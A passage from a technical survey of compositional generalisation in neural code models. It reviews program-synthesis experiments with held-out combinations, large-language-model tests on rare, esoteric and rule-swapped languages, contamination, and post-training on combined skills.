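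The measured exponent for GPT-2-style transformers was 2.26, and it stayed about the same when the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With 50 symbols, a model had to train on around 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations of known table entries, about a third, to get the rest right. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance however long training lasted. Within the coverage, the model learned inputs with many supporting contexts much sooner than those with few.

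Some structures make substitution much harder. Compare these two programs:

```
s = a + b; return s * c;
s = a + b; return s * b;
```

In the first, a = 1, b = 4 and a = 2, b = 3 are interchangeable, since both give s = 5. In the second, the outputs are 20 and 15, because `b` also affects the result directly. Chang and colleagues call this *path ambiguity* and tested it with random tables instead of arithmetic. Even with nearly all possible combinations in the training data, the transformer didn't generalise fully in the normal training time. After extremely long training it reached 96%, but it had formed a separate internal representation of the intermediate result for each value of the repeated variable. Training the model to write out the intermediate result reduced the amount of data needed, but didn't fully solve this problem. The same structure is common in real programs, which often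 reuse variables.

The theorem covers only learners that rely on substitution. Chang and colleagues name two other ways to generalise: using a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, and reusing the same operation in several places. Code offers many opportunities for both. Regularity of this kind probably also explains much of the difference from Redhardt and colleagues' results, since a network can learn the rule for adding weighted modules once but has to learn each entry of a random table separately.

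### When a new program isn't really new

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) examine short programs that apply several functions to a string in sequence. Their *direct* models learn to predict only the final output, and their *step-by-step* models also learn to write the result after each function. The sequence of functions in each test program didn't occur in training.

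In one dataset, each of six functions replaces letters according to its own random table. The direct models learned the training programs perfectly but got 0% of the new ones right, even those with only two functions. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the new programs. Both kinds of model trained on the same programs, so coverage can't explain the difference. A direct model can fit its data by learning one combined letter table for each program, without separating the functions. Intermediate results show what each function does by itself, so they constrain the rule a model can learn much more tightly.

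In a second dataset, with functions such as sorting the letters and extracting the vowels, direct models did far better. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to *composition equivalence*, where two different sequences of functions do the same thing. For example, sorting a string and shifting each letter forward by one, with z becoming a, gives the same result in either order unless the string contains a z. For six different random letters, both orders give the same answer 77% of the time. A model trained on one order can therefore get most cases of the other right without composing anything.

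To test this explanation, researchers grouped programs by how often their outputs agreed, then varied how many test programs had another program from their group in the training set. Accuracy rose from nearly 0% when none did to about 80% when all did.

Two programs counted as related if their outputs matched on just 1% of inputs, which is a very loose meaning of "equivalent". When the threshold was 95%, direct models scored 84% even on programs with no counterpart in training. Pruthi and colleagues reasonably reply that many of these programs still shared weaker similarities with training programs. If so, the models benefit from partial overlap in behaviour, not only from training programs that do exactly the same thing.

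By this functional standard, the `while` version of the line-counting loop is familiar if the `for` version was in the training data. Its form is new, and code2vec may have no row for its paths, but a model could still name it correctly by recognising what it does. High accuracy on unseen arrangements is therefore weak evidence of composition unless the test programs also do something new. Pruthi and colleagues found signs of the same effect when they fine-tuned a pretrained model to predict the output of real programs.

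They also measured *module coverage*, or how much the positions of functions differ between training and test programs:

D = (1/k) Σ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

Here Tⱼ is the function in position j of a program with k functions, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If two functions fill the first position 90% and 10% of the time in training but 10% and 90% in the test, that position contributes 1.76. If the shares don't change, it contributes nothing. Accuracy fell as D grew for both direct and step-by-step models. The step-by-step models also did well only on programs about as long as those in training, so writing out intermediate results helped much more with new combinations than with new lengths.

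## Program synthesis with whole regions of syntax held out of training

SCAN and COGS each leave a few chosen combinations out of the training data. If a programming language is small enough, researchers can list every program up to a given length. They can then measure how far each test program is from the training programs and hold out an entire region of the language.

The usual task is *program synthesis from examples*. A model receives input-output pairs (I₁, O₁), …, (Iₙ, Oₙ) and has to write a program P such that P(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for every pair. For instance, an input might be "TURING, Alan" and its output "Alan.Turing". The examples specify what the program should do but not how to write it, so many different programs can be correct.

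### Seven million arithmetic programs

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) uses a language with one input x, four arithmetic operators (+, −, ×, /) and five functions (sin, cos, exp, log and √). A program may contain up to six operators and functions in total. The language has no constants, but programs can build some, such as 0 from x − x and 1 from exp(x − x). Voigt and colleagues discarded programs that gave too few valid results, which left about 7 million.

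Each program has one position in a space of syntax and another in a space of behaviour. The syntax position comes from cutting the program's tree into small overlapping pieces, counting the pieces, compressing the counts to 32 numbers, and scaling the result to length one. The behaviour position comes from running the program on a fixed set of inputs, rescaling the outputs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compressing the result to 32 numbers. The distance between two programs in either space is the straight-line distance between their positions. Programs can be close in one space and far apart in the other. For example, the trees of exp(x) and log(x) differ in a single node, but their curves are very different. The program x + x − x behaves identically to x, although its tree is larger.

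Rescaling removes differences in size. The outputs 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22, so x and x + x have the same position in the space of behaviour. In this study, a behaviour therefore counts as new only if its curve has a new shape.

The models were transformers with two to eight layers. Each was trained from scratch on a million programs, with 1,000 input-output pairs per program, and tested on 1,000 other programs. The main text describes the output as individual characters, but the supplement describes it as a list of operator symbols, such as exp, cos, ×, x, x for exp(cos(x × x)). In either form, a model can write all 7 million programs, so a missing vocabulary entry can't explain a failure on any of them.

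A program counts as correct if it gives the right output for all 1,000 inputs, even if its tree differs from the original. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten programs are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

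### New frequencies

Voigt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which test programs can differ from training programs. In a *density shift*, both come from the same region but with different frequencies. For example, sines might be common in training and rare in the test. In a *support shift*, the test programs come from a region that contains no training programs at all. (In statistics, the support of a distribution is the set of things that have a probability above zero.)

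To study density shifts, they sampled the 7 million programs in three ways. The *syntactic* sample favours programs with few close neighbours in syntax. A program's chance of being chosen is proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. The *semantic* sample does the same with distances in behaviour. The *diverse* sample gives every distinct behaviour the same chance, however many programs produce it, and includes different programs that produce it. The table shows pass@1 for a model trained on each sample.

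| Training sample | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The semantic model had the highest score on its own kind of test, but scored two thirds lower on the others. The diverse model scored about 19% on all three, and did slightly better on the syntactic test than the model trained for it. Since the diverse model's scores were so similar, the other two models' drops are probably due to their training data rather than to some tests being harder. All three models trained on the same number of programs, so choosing different programs was enough to double the score on an unfamiliar test, from about 10% to 19%.

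### An empty region

For the support shift, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the centre of each space that enclosed 80% of the programs. They trained models only on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on other programs from inside it and on programs from the outer 20%.

| Space | Measure | Inner region | Outer region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | pass@1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
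| Behaviour | pass@10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Syntax | pass@1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Syntax | pass@10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

Unfamiliar behaviour didn't lower the score, but unfamiliar syntax lowered pass@1 by 5.8 percentage points, which is the relative fall of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract. Generating ten programs per task instead of one raised the scores on both familiar and unfamiliar syntax, but widened the gap between them to 11 points.

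These models evidently coped better with new input than with new output. The test of new behaviour gives the model unfamiliar input-output pairs, which it can often answer with a familiar kind of tree. In the test of new syntax, the original program has an unfamiliar tree, and the model may have to write one.

The models also wrote an invalid program in only 20 to 26 of 1,000 tests. Many of their wrong programs came close to the right curve. So they had learned the grammar but didn't find the combination of operators that matched exactly.

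### Was the outer region just harder?

No model trained on the outer region of syntax, so its programs may be harder to find even for a model that has seen many like them. A model trained there and tested on other outer programs would settle this. The best available evidence is that the diverse model did as well on the syntactic test, which has many isolated programs, as on the other two tests. Unusual syntax therefore doesn't seem especially hard once the training data cover it. But the syntactic test includes programs from the whole space, so it is weak evidence about the outer 20% in particular.

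Greater length is an unlikely explanation, because no program has more than six operators and the models solved roughly the same proportion of programs at each length.

Equivalent programs complicate the comparison further. If a test program in the outer region is a roundabout way of writing sin(x), the model can pass by writing sin(x), which needs no unfamiliar syntax. The 13.0% may therefore overstate the model's ability to write new kinds of tree. As in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, equivalents can also raise the score on programs close to the training data, which here are those in the inner region.

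Voigt and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each behaviour. Scores fell sharply, to a pass@1 of about 0.4% inside the region of syntax and 0.2% outside it. The relative drop between the two grew to 56%, so the alternative programs in the main experiment don't explain the original gap. But the models solved only about four tasks out of 1,000 inside the region and two outside it, averaged over five runs. Voigt and colleagues call the alternative programs a "crutch" for the models in the main experiment. That may be right, but the new training set was also only a tenth of the size, which may have lowered the scores too.

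Larger models did better everywhere, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about the same number of points, but the gap in syntax widened. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental bottleneck in transformers, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Their largest model had eight layers, vectors of 384 numbers and roughly 14 million parameters, and a trend among such small models may not continue in models thousands of times larger. The models also had to write each program without working through intermediate steps, which Voigt and colleagues name as a limitation.

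Outside their training distribution, the models mostly solved the programs closest to a training program. The paper compares this to "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", in which a model fills the gaps between known examples without composing anything. A model that did compose could show the same pattern if it had learned its rules from data with limited coverage.

### Five kinds of held-out composition

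A distance measure combines many kinds of novelty into one number. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) instead defines five specific ways to hold out compositions. It builds on *Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2022), which introduced seven such tests and the first dataset of this kind based on input-output examples.

The tests used two small languages. In RobustFill, a program joins several pieces of text, such as the first word of the input and a full stop. In DeepCoder, a program applies one operation per line to lists of whole numbers. The next table gives the DeepCoder version of each test. Group A contains Map and simple operations such as Sort, Take and Reverse. Group B contains operations that apply a function along a list or select by a condition, such as Scanl1, which produces running totals when used with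 addition, and Filter.

| Test | Training programs | Test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | One to four lines | Five lines |
| Different concepts | All lines from A, or all from B | A and B mixed |
| Switched order | A first, then B | B first, then A |
| New operation | Scanl1 alone, or longer programs without it | Scanl1 in longer programs |
| Added functionality | Scanl1 with subtraction or minimum | Scanl1 with addition, multiplication or maximum |

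The first test covers unseen size, and the other four cover unseen combinations. In the fifth test, the new combination occurs within a single line.

Equivalent programs can undermine tests like these too. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, held out 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations on coloured grids. The training data also included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of every program. Capone checked the held-out programs against all of these and found that only 6 of the pairs and 100 of the triples computed anything new.

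For DeepCoder, Shi and colleagues listed all programs up to a maximum length and kept a test task only if all its shortest solutions were of the held-out kind. A longer solution of the training kind might still exist, and they acknowledge that this is extremely difficult to rule out.

### Predicting the next result before the next line

ExeDec alternates between two transformers. A *subgoal model* uses the examples to predict what the next line of the program should produce, and a *synthesiser model* writes a line to produce it. The system runs this line, adds the actual result to the available data, and repeats until it reaches the required output.

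In one test of different concepts, the inputs were the list [5, −2, 1] and the number 2, and the required output was [3, 5]. ExeDec solved it in three steps:

| Step | Predicted result | Line of code | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [5, 3, 4] | Running totals of the list | [5, 3, 4] |
| 2 | [5, 3] | Take the first 2 | [5, 3] |
| 3 | [3, 5] | Sort | [3, 5] |

(The system had to satisfy two further examples with the same program.)

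A transformer that wrote the whole program directly also began with running totals, which belong to group B. It then used Filter and ZipWith, also from group B, and got the wrong answer. Staying within one group was a sensible pattern to learn, since the training programs never mixed them, but this task required both. When Shi and colleagues supplied the running totals as the input, the same transformer solved the rest of the task, so it could handle the remaining operations, but not after an operation from the other group.

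ExeDec is less exposed to this pattern because its synthesiser sees only the current data and the next result, not the earlier lines or the final output. The table compares it with a version that also works line by line but predicts no intermediate results, and with the direct transformer. "Familiar" means new tasks of the same kind as those in training, and "held out" is the average over the five tests. Each system kept ten candidates in its beam search.

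| System | RobustFill, familiar | RobustFill, held out | DeepCoder, familiar | DeepCoder, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeDec | 95.5% | 87.0% | 61.2% | 23.1% |
| Line by line, no subgoals | 94.9% | 80.2% | 64.7% | 18.1% |
| Direct transformer | 90.9% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 5.7% |

The systems perform fairly similarly on familiar tasks, so an ordinary test set would have shown little of the difference between them. ExeDec's two models together have more parameters than the direct transformer, but a smaller version of ExeDec with about as many parameters as the transformer still scored 85.9% and 21.4% on the held-out tasks.

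ExeDec's lead on DeepCoder depends heavily on search. With a single candidate instead of ten, it solved only 8.4% of the held-out tasks, compared with 4.9% for the direct transformer. A wider beam helps ExeDec more than the transformer because ExeDec can try different intermediate results, run the code, and drop the attempts that fail.

ExeDec also had more informative training data. Its models learned from programs already divided into steps, with the correct result of each step. Such data is easy to produce for an artificial language, but ordinary software isn't already divided into natural steps.

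Dividing a program into lines can't help much when the new element is inside a single line. On DeepCoder, when the synthesiser was given the correct intermediate result, it wrote a suitable line 98.9% of the time on familiar tasks but 60.0% of the time in the test of added functionality.

### Does the plan matter?

ExeDec keeps most of its advantage over the direct transformer when it doesn't predict intermediate results. On the held-out tasks, this version achieves 85% of the total gain in RobustFill and 71% in DeepCoder. Working line by line and running the code therefore seem to matter more than predicting intermediate results.

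*Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) tests this more directly. Its system, REGISM, keeps ExeDec's trained synthesiser and removes the subgoal model. REGISM gives the synthesiser the final output as if a single line could produce it, runs the line it returns, and tries again from the resulting data. The synthesiser was never trained on tasks that need several lines, so neither it nor the loop that calls it has learned to plan.

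REGISM did nearly as well as ExeDec on DeepCoder overall, but it did poorly on longer programs. ExeDec also did better when a task mixed the two groups of operations. Both exceptions make sense, since a long program may need a first line whose result looks nothing like the final output.

ExeDec's subgoals on DeepCoder tasks were often poor. One task required the running maximum of a list, so that [42, −48] becomes [42, 42], which a single Scanl1 can compute. ExeDec's subgoal model instead predicted [−48, 42], and the synthesiser sorted the list to produce it. A second line then took the larger number at each position of the two lists, which gives the right answer for the examples. In general, ExeDec used more lines than the original programs, which gave the synthesiser more chances to correct a bad plan. In RobustFill, where the output is assembled piece by piece, the predicted results mostly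 matched the original steps.

Zenkner and colleagues conclude that repeated calls to the synthesiser account for most of the performance. This is convincing for DeepCoder, the only language in which they tested REGISM. It doesn't make decomposition unimportant, because REGISM's synthesiser learned from programs divided into single lines, and the system still builds its answer one line at a time. REGISM's results do show less need for a separate model that predicts what each line should produce.

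Running partial programs has helped with other tasks too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) compared methods on coloured-grid puzzles and found that synthesis guided by execution was better at composing new solutions than fine-tuning a model on each puzzle's examples.

### Training programs that could have been shorter

A model learns little about composition from a two-step program if a single step does the same job. For example, mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Even when both steps are necessary in general, the examples may not show this. If every example grid is symmetric, a program that mirrors the grid and recolours it can give the same outputs as one that only recolours it.

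*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* measured the effect of such shortcuts. Its language for transforming grids has 119 operations. Qwen3-8B trained on 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step programs, then had 64 attempts at each new two-step task. The test tasks all genuinely needed two steps. Only the two-step programs in the training data varied:

| Two-step training programs | Examples chosen to rule out one-step solutions | Ordinary examples |
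|---|---|---|
| Both steps needed | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| One step would do | 0.6% | 0.1% |

All four versions trained on the same number of two-step programs, so the results depended on whether a model could fit the data without composing. With 250 suitable programs instead of 100, the score rose to 33.6%, but the model solved only 2.2% of three-step tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct programs, didn't make up for missing examples. A model trained only on one-step programs still solved at most 1% of two-step tasks after reinforcement learning. As in the arithmetic experiment, the model had to write its answer without reasoning first.

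### A programming language that the model learns itself

In all these experiments, people designed the language. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) presents the *Neural Language Interpreter* (NLI), a model that learns its own language from a table of 512 initially meaningless tokens. An encoder reads the input-output examples and writes a short program in these tokens. A second network, the interpreter, executes the program one token at a time, changing the data a little at each step, and its final state is the predicted output. Training rewards only correct outputs, so the model must learn what each token should do.

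Like an LSTM, the interpreter uses the same weights at every step, so it can run programs longer than those in training. A special "skip this step" token pads short programs to the same number of positions.

Choosing a token is an all-or-nothing decision, and training by small adjustments needs choices that can change gradually. NLI therefore uses a weighted mixture of tokens:

z = softmax((l + g) / τ)

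Here l is the list of token scores, g is random noise, and τ is a temperature that falls during training, so the mixture gradually approaches a single token. Without the noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would get weights of 53% and 47% at a temperature of 8, but 88% and 12% at 0.5.

Because the choices can change gradually, NLI can also improve a program after training. For a new task, it takes the encoder's program as a first guess, makes over a thousand random variations of it, and adjusts each one in 100 small steps so that the interpreter gives the right outputs for the known examples. This adjusts only the programs, not the networks' weights. The model is then tested on a new input.

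Macfarlane and colleagues tried this on lists of 20 items. The table shows how often the models were right on held-out tasks. The comparison models include one that adjusts its weights for each task and others that search for a good program vector.

| Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Best comparison model | NLI without search | NLI with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a list left by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 | 3% | 0% | 99% |
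| Shift by 7 to 9 places | Shift by 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One operation at a time | Two or more in sequence | 29% | 17% | 91% |

Every model was at least 95% correct on tasks of the training kind.

In the first experiment, the learned language is simple enough to read. Token 231 shifts the list by one place and token 476 shifts it by two. For a shift of eight, which never occurred in training, the search found a program with four copies of 231 and two of 476.

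NLI's language could express a shift of eight, and its interpreter could execute one correctly. But the encoder, which had only needed programs for shifts of up to five in training, didn't write the right program without search. Sampling more programs from the encoder raised the score on longer shifts to only 10%. The search succeeded because it used the examples to correct the encoder's first guess.

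But the tasks are very narrow. Two of the three involve a single kind of operation, and the third has a library of a little over 20 operations. The tokens can't take arguments, so the model can't learn one token for "add k" and then choose k, and its programs can't branch depending on the data. The search also takes a lot of computation. For the third task, it used 8,192 starting points with 100 steps each, or about 819,000 adjustments per problem.

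On DeepCoder, which has a larger set of operations, NLI was only competitive with ExeDec. That is still a good result for a model trained without seeing any programs, though the tasks differ slightly because ExeDec has to write code and NLI only has to predict an output. Among the models trained on examples alone, NLI did better on longer programs and mixed concepts, while an earlier model that stores a whole program as one vector did better on switched order and added functionality.

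A learned code isn't always made of such reusable parts. In Capone's experiment, one network described a grid transformation in eight invented symbols and a second network carried it out. Depending on how the first network was trained, the two networks got 15.8% or 19.1% of the genuinely new triples right, compared with 19.2% when the first could send unrestricted numbers instead of symbols. Yet the message for a pair of operations contained the usual message for one of them in at most 4% of cases. The networks solved fewer than a fifth of the new combinations, but they did so without a code that visibly reused its parts.

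## Large language models on unfamiliar code and new sequences

In experiments with small artificial languages, researchers choose the training programs themselves, so they know which test programs are new. Large language models train on trillions of words of text and code, and most developers keep the details of that data secret. When a model solves a test problem, outsiders usually can't tell whether its training data contained the whole solution, parts of it, or nothing similar.

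### When the training data are unknown

The best-known problem is *contamination*, where test items also occur in the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) describes a 2024 study that tested models on a popular set of school maths problems and a fresh set of the same kind. Some models did up to 8% worse on the fresh set.

Partial exposure is harder to rule out. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call it *combination leakage* in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. For example, researchers might fine-tune a pretrained model on Java code after removing every `while` loop that has a call as its condition and an increment in its body, but the pretraining data probably contained thousands of such loops. Splits like those in SCAN and COGS therefore give much less assurance that a structure is new to a pretrained model than to one trained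 from scratch. Even with access to the pretraining corpus, researchers couldn't rule out exposure by searching for copies, because the search would miss the same solution written with other variable names or in another language.

Researchers mostly avoid this problem by testing models on languages that are rare in public code, on familiar languages with changed rules, or on problems that appeared after training ended.

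### Rare and private languages

Gleam and MoonBit are general-purpose programming languages whose first stable versions date from 2024. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard tasks into these two languages and seven older ones. GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models, all now old, solved 59–89% of the tasks in Python and Java but at most 1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

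The models got no description of the language, so they had to know its keywords and built-in functions already, which makes this mostly a test of unseen atoms. The scores rose to about 15% with more training on the little public code available. The scores passed 25% when Giagnorio and colleagues also restored the models' ability to follow instructions, which this training can damage.

*AgentScript-Eval* (2026) is a more recent test, with 100 tasks taken from real development work in AgentScript, the language Salesforce uses to define conversational agents. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of five models, solved 25% of the tasks when it wrote one program per task. A task counted as solved if the program passed every check in at least one of three runs. The model solved 53% of the tasks that involved improving a working program, 22.5% of those that involved repairing one, and none that required a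 new program. An existing program already contains many of the language's keywords and shows how they fit together, while a model writing a new program has to supply them itself.

Opus solved 33% of the tasks when it could compile, run and correct its programs. Adding well-written instructions about the language raised this to 37%, the best result. In that setup, 98% of the programs compiled, so most of the remaining failures were programs that ran but did the wrong thing. One such mistake is using the `require_user_confirmation` setting, which makes an agent stop and ask for approval, in a simple lookup.

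*AgentScript-Eval* describes the language as absent from public corpora, but Salesforce has published a guide to it online, so the models may have seen a few examples. It is generally hard to prove that a model never saw a language in training. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests models on FORM, a language for symbolic calculations. Without documentation, no model, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, wrote a valid program for one set of tasks. The paper concludes that FORM hardly occurs in training data. But GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of another set without documentation, so either it had learned some FORM or the grading rubric for that set was lenient.

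### Few parts, very long programs

Esoteric programming languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes, separate unseen atoms from unseen combinations more cleanly. Many have so few parts that a prompt can explain all of them. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. The program `,+.` reads a character, adds one to its code and prints the result, so it turns A into B. More complex programs use the same eight commands in long sequences that are almost certainly new.

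Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, along with documentation for five esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the highest score with any prompting method was 11.2%, and nearly all the successes were on the 20 easiest problems.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let models work as agents that could edit files and test their programs any number of times. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on four of the five languages and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. The table combines GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck from the two studies.

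| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Give one answer | 2 |
| Correct its answer up to five times, using the interpreter's output | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| Work as an agent, with no such restriction | 79 |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. For example, `print("+" * 65 + ".")` outputs 65 plus signs and a full stop, which is a Brainfuck program that prints A. On one problem, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed, then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck passed every test. In Python, an agent can name memory cells and reuse pieces that work, so it doesn't have to keep track of thousands of symbols.

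The agents used this strategy without being told to. A written description of it barely helped weaker models, but ready-made Python helper functions raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores in their first study to the scarcity of these languages in training data. Scarcity is only part of the explanation, because Brainfuck is also very hard for people. By their count, GitHub has 2,028 projects about Brainfuck and only 125 about Whitespace, a language made of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Yet Sonnet, working as an agent, solved all the Whitespace problems but only 15% of the Brainfuck ones. GPT-5.4's score on Whitespace rose from 0% in the first study to 100% in the second, so its earlier failure can't have been due to an inability to work out the language.

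### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Researchers can also keep a language's symbols and change what they do. Take this fragment:

```
i = 0;
while (i > 3) { i = (i - 1); }
```

Under the usual rules, the loop never runs and `i` stays 0. If `>` means "less than" and `-` means "plus", the loop runs three times and `i` ends at 3. A model that relies on what such code normally does will output 0, even if the prompt states the new rules carefully.

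In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a small C-like language with formal rules and asked for the final values of a program's variables. People wrote the short programs, which have a median length of 19 lines. A random generator produced the long ones, which have a median of 794. The ranges in the table cover two ways of writing the rules.

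| Model | Short, usual rules | Short, swapped | Long, usual rules | Long, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100% | 97–98% | 69% | 26–39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99–100% | 79% | 51–55% | 14–17% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7–71% | 15–16% | 0% |

Most of the other models did far worse. Llama 3.3 70B, even when it wrote out its reasoning, fell from about 76% to 3% on the short programs. Most of the models could match a formal rule to its description almost perfectly, so an inability to read the rules doesn't explain the low scores.

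Gemini's score on short programs shows that a model can follow rules that contradict its training. Length alone may explain much of its drop on long programs, although the drop looks like a return to the rules it learned in training. The short programs take a median of 20 steps to run, and the long ones take 190. A model that made an error in 0.5% of steps would get about 90% of 20-step programs right, but only about 39% of 190-step programs.

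Another version of the test replaced the usual operators with unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian script. On the short programs, this hurt performance much less than swapping operators did, as one would expect if the model's main difficulty is suppressing an old meaning.

A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), tested whether open models of up to 32 billion parameters could predict whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. New symbols lowered scores more than swapped symbols did, the reverse of the earlier result. On the short programs, the median drop was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped ones.

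The two results probably differ because predicting final values requires a model to apply every swapped operator, while finding an error usually doesn't. Of the five kinds of error in the follow-up, only division by zero involves a swapped operator. A model that missed every division by zero and got everything else right would score 83%, and the three best models scored between 71% and 81% under swapped rules.

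These models are all at least a year behind current ones, which may well do better. The experiments are still a reason to be cautious about high scores on ordinary programs, because a model can get them either by following the rules or by knowing what such programs usually do.

### Problems newer than the training data

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, keeps adding recent ones so that testers can choose those published after a model's training ended. Newer models may still have trained on problems that were recent when they were added. Sharma and colleagues list results on the sixth version, from 2025, for models released later. Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%, but on the esoteric languages Kimi averaged 11.3% and GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. These scores don't show whether Kimi trained on some of the LiveCodeBench problems or is simply good at Python and bad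 at adapting to a new language.

Competition problems often vary a known theme, so even a recent problem may be only partly new. A model trained on other problems with the same theme has already seen much of the solution.

### Does training on skills teach a model to combine them?

Since researchers can't control what a pretrained model has already seen, some control its later training instead. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simple operations on data structures. Counting positions from 0, inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] is a single-step task with the answer [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might follow that insertion by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

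One copy of Qwen3-4B was trained with rewards for single-step tasks and another with rewards for combined tasks. The first got better at single steps but gained little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The second improved on those sequences and did about as well as the first on single steps. Two other models showed the same asymmetry.

Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps correctly 60% of the time, and thirty steps 21% of the time. He and colleagues add that the lists a model receives midway through a sequence may differ from those in the single-step exercises.

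Extra practice could also explain the second copy's advantage, except in the hardest case, where a model had to work out several branches and then merge their results. The second copy had more practice because both copies had the same number of training steps, but each combined task contains several operations. In the hardest case, all versions were almost perfect at the single steps, yet the copy trained on single steps quickly dropped to nearly zero on the combined task as the inputs grew. The copy trained on combined tasks did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply with length.

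Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) found even less transfer when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on English sentences. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, they taught the model ten transformations, such as turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist". The dataset also contains eight pairs of transformations, such as making a sentence passive and then turning it into a question. They trained the model on six of these pairs and tested it on the other two.

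Without the result of the first transformation, the model got 0% exactly right on both the new pairs and the pairs it had practised, so its score on the new pairs means little by itself. When given that result, it got 83% of the practised pairs exactly right but only 5% of the new ones, or 9% in a version trained without intermediate results. Only one transformation remained in these tests, and the model got 96% of single transformations right when they came alone. It seems to have learned each pair's label as the name of one fixed procedure.

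Still, the model was old and small, and it was fine-tuned on about 500 examples per pair. Chen and colleagues suspect that the lack of data limited its performance. The study is better evidence about fine-tuning on a little data than about what large models can do.

### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues avoid combination leakage by holding out no examples. They show a model every example and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. If the model has found the parts and how they combine, the program should be short.

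In their task, the input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controls four of the cells. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. The best program contains one rule for each of the eight letter values, and each rule links one letter to four cells, for a size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply lists all the examples has a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every wrong output adds 20, the cost of listing that example separately. The score C rescales the total size L to a range from 0 to 100:

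C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

A program with the eight ideal rules but two wrong outputs has L = 80 and a score of 86.

o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 when it controlled a square block, 27 when it controlled a column, and 0.7 when it controlled four cells picked at random. The ideal program is the same size in all four cases. For the random cells, o3-mini's programs made almost no errors but averaged 318 in size, so it was practically listing the examples. It found the compositional rule only when the rule followed a pattern common in text and code.

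The models in this experiment are from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is useful because it distinguishes a model that has found the rule from one that has memorised every case, even when both give the right outputs. But it tests whether a model can discover a rule and write it down, and a model might use a rule correctly without being able to do that.

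### Cutting a long task into familiar calls

An agent can give the network a task in parts. The program around a model, called a *harness*, controls what text goes into each call and what happens to the output. In a *recursive language model*, the long input stays in a file. The main model receives only small parts of it and writes code that can call the model again on selected pieces.

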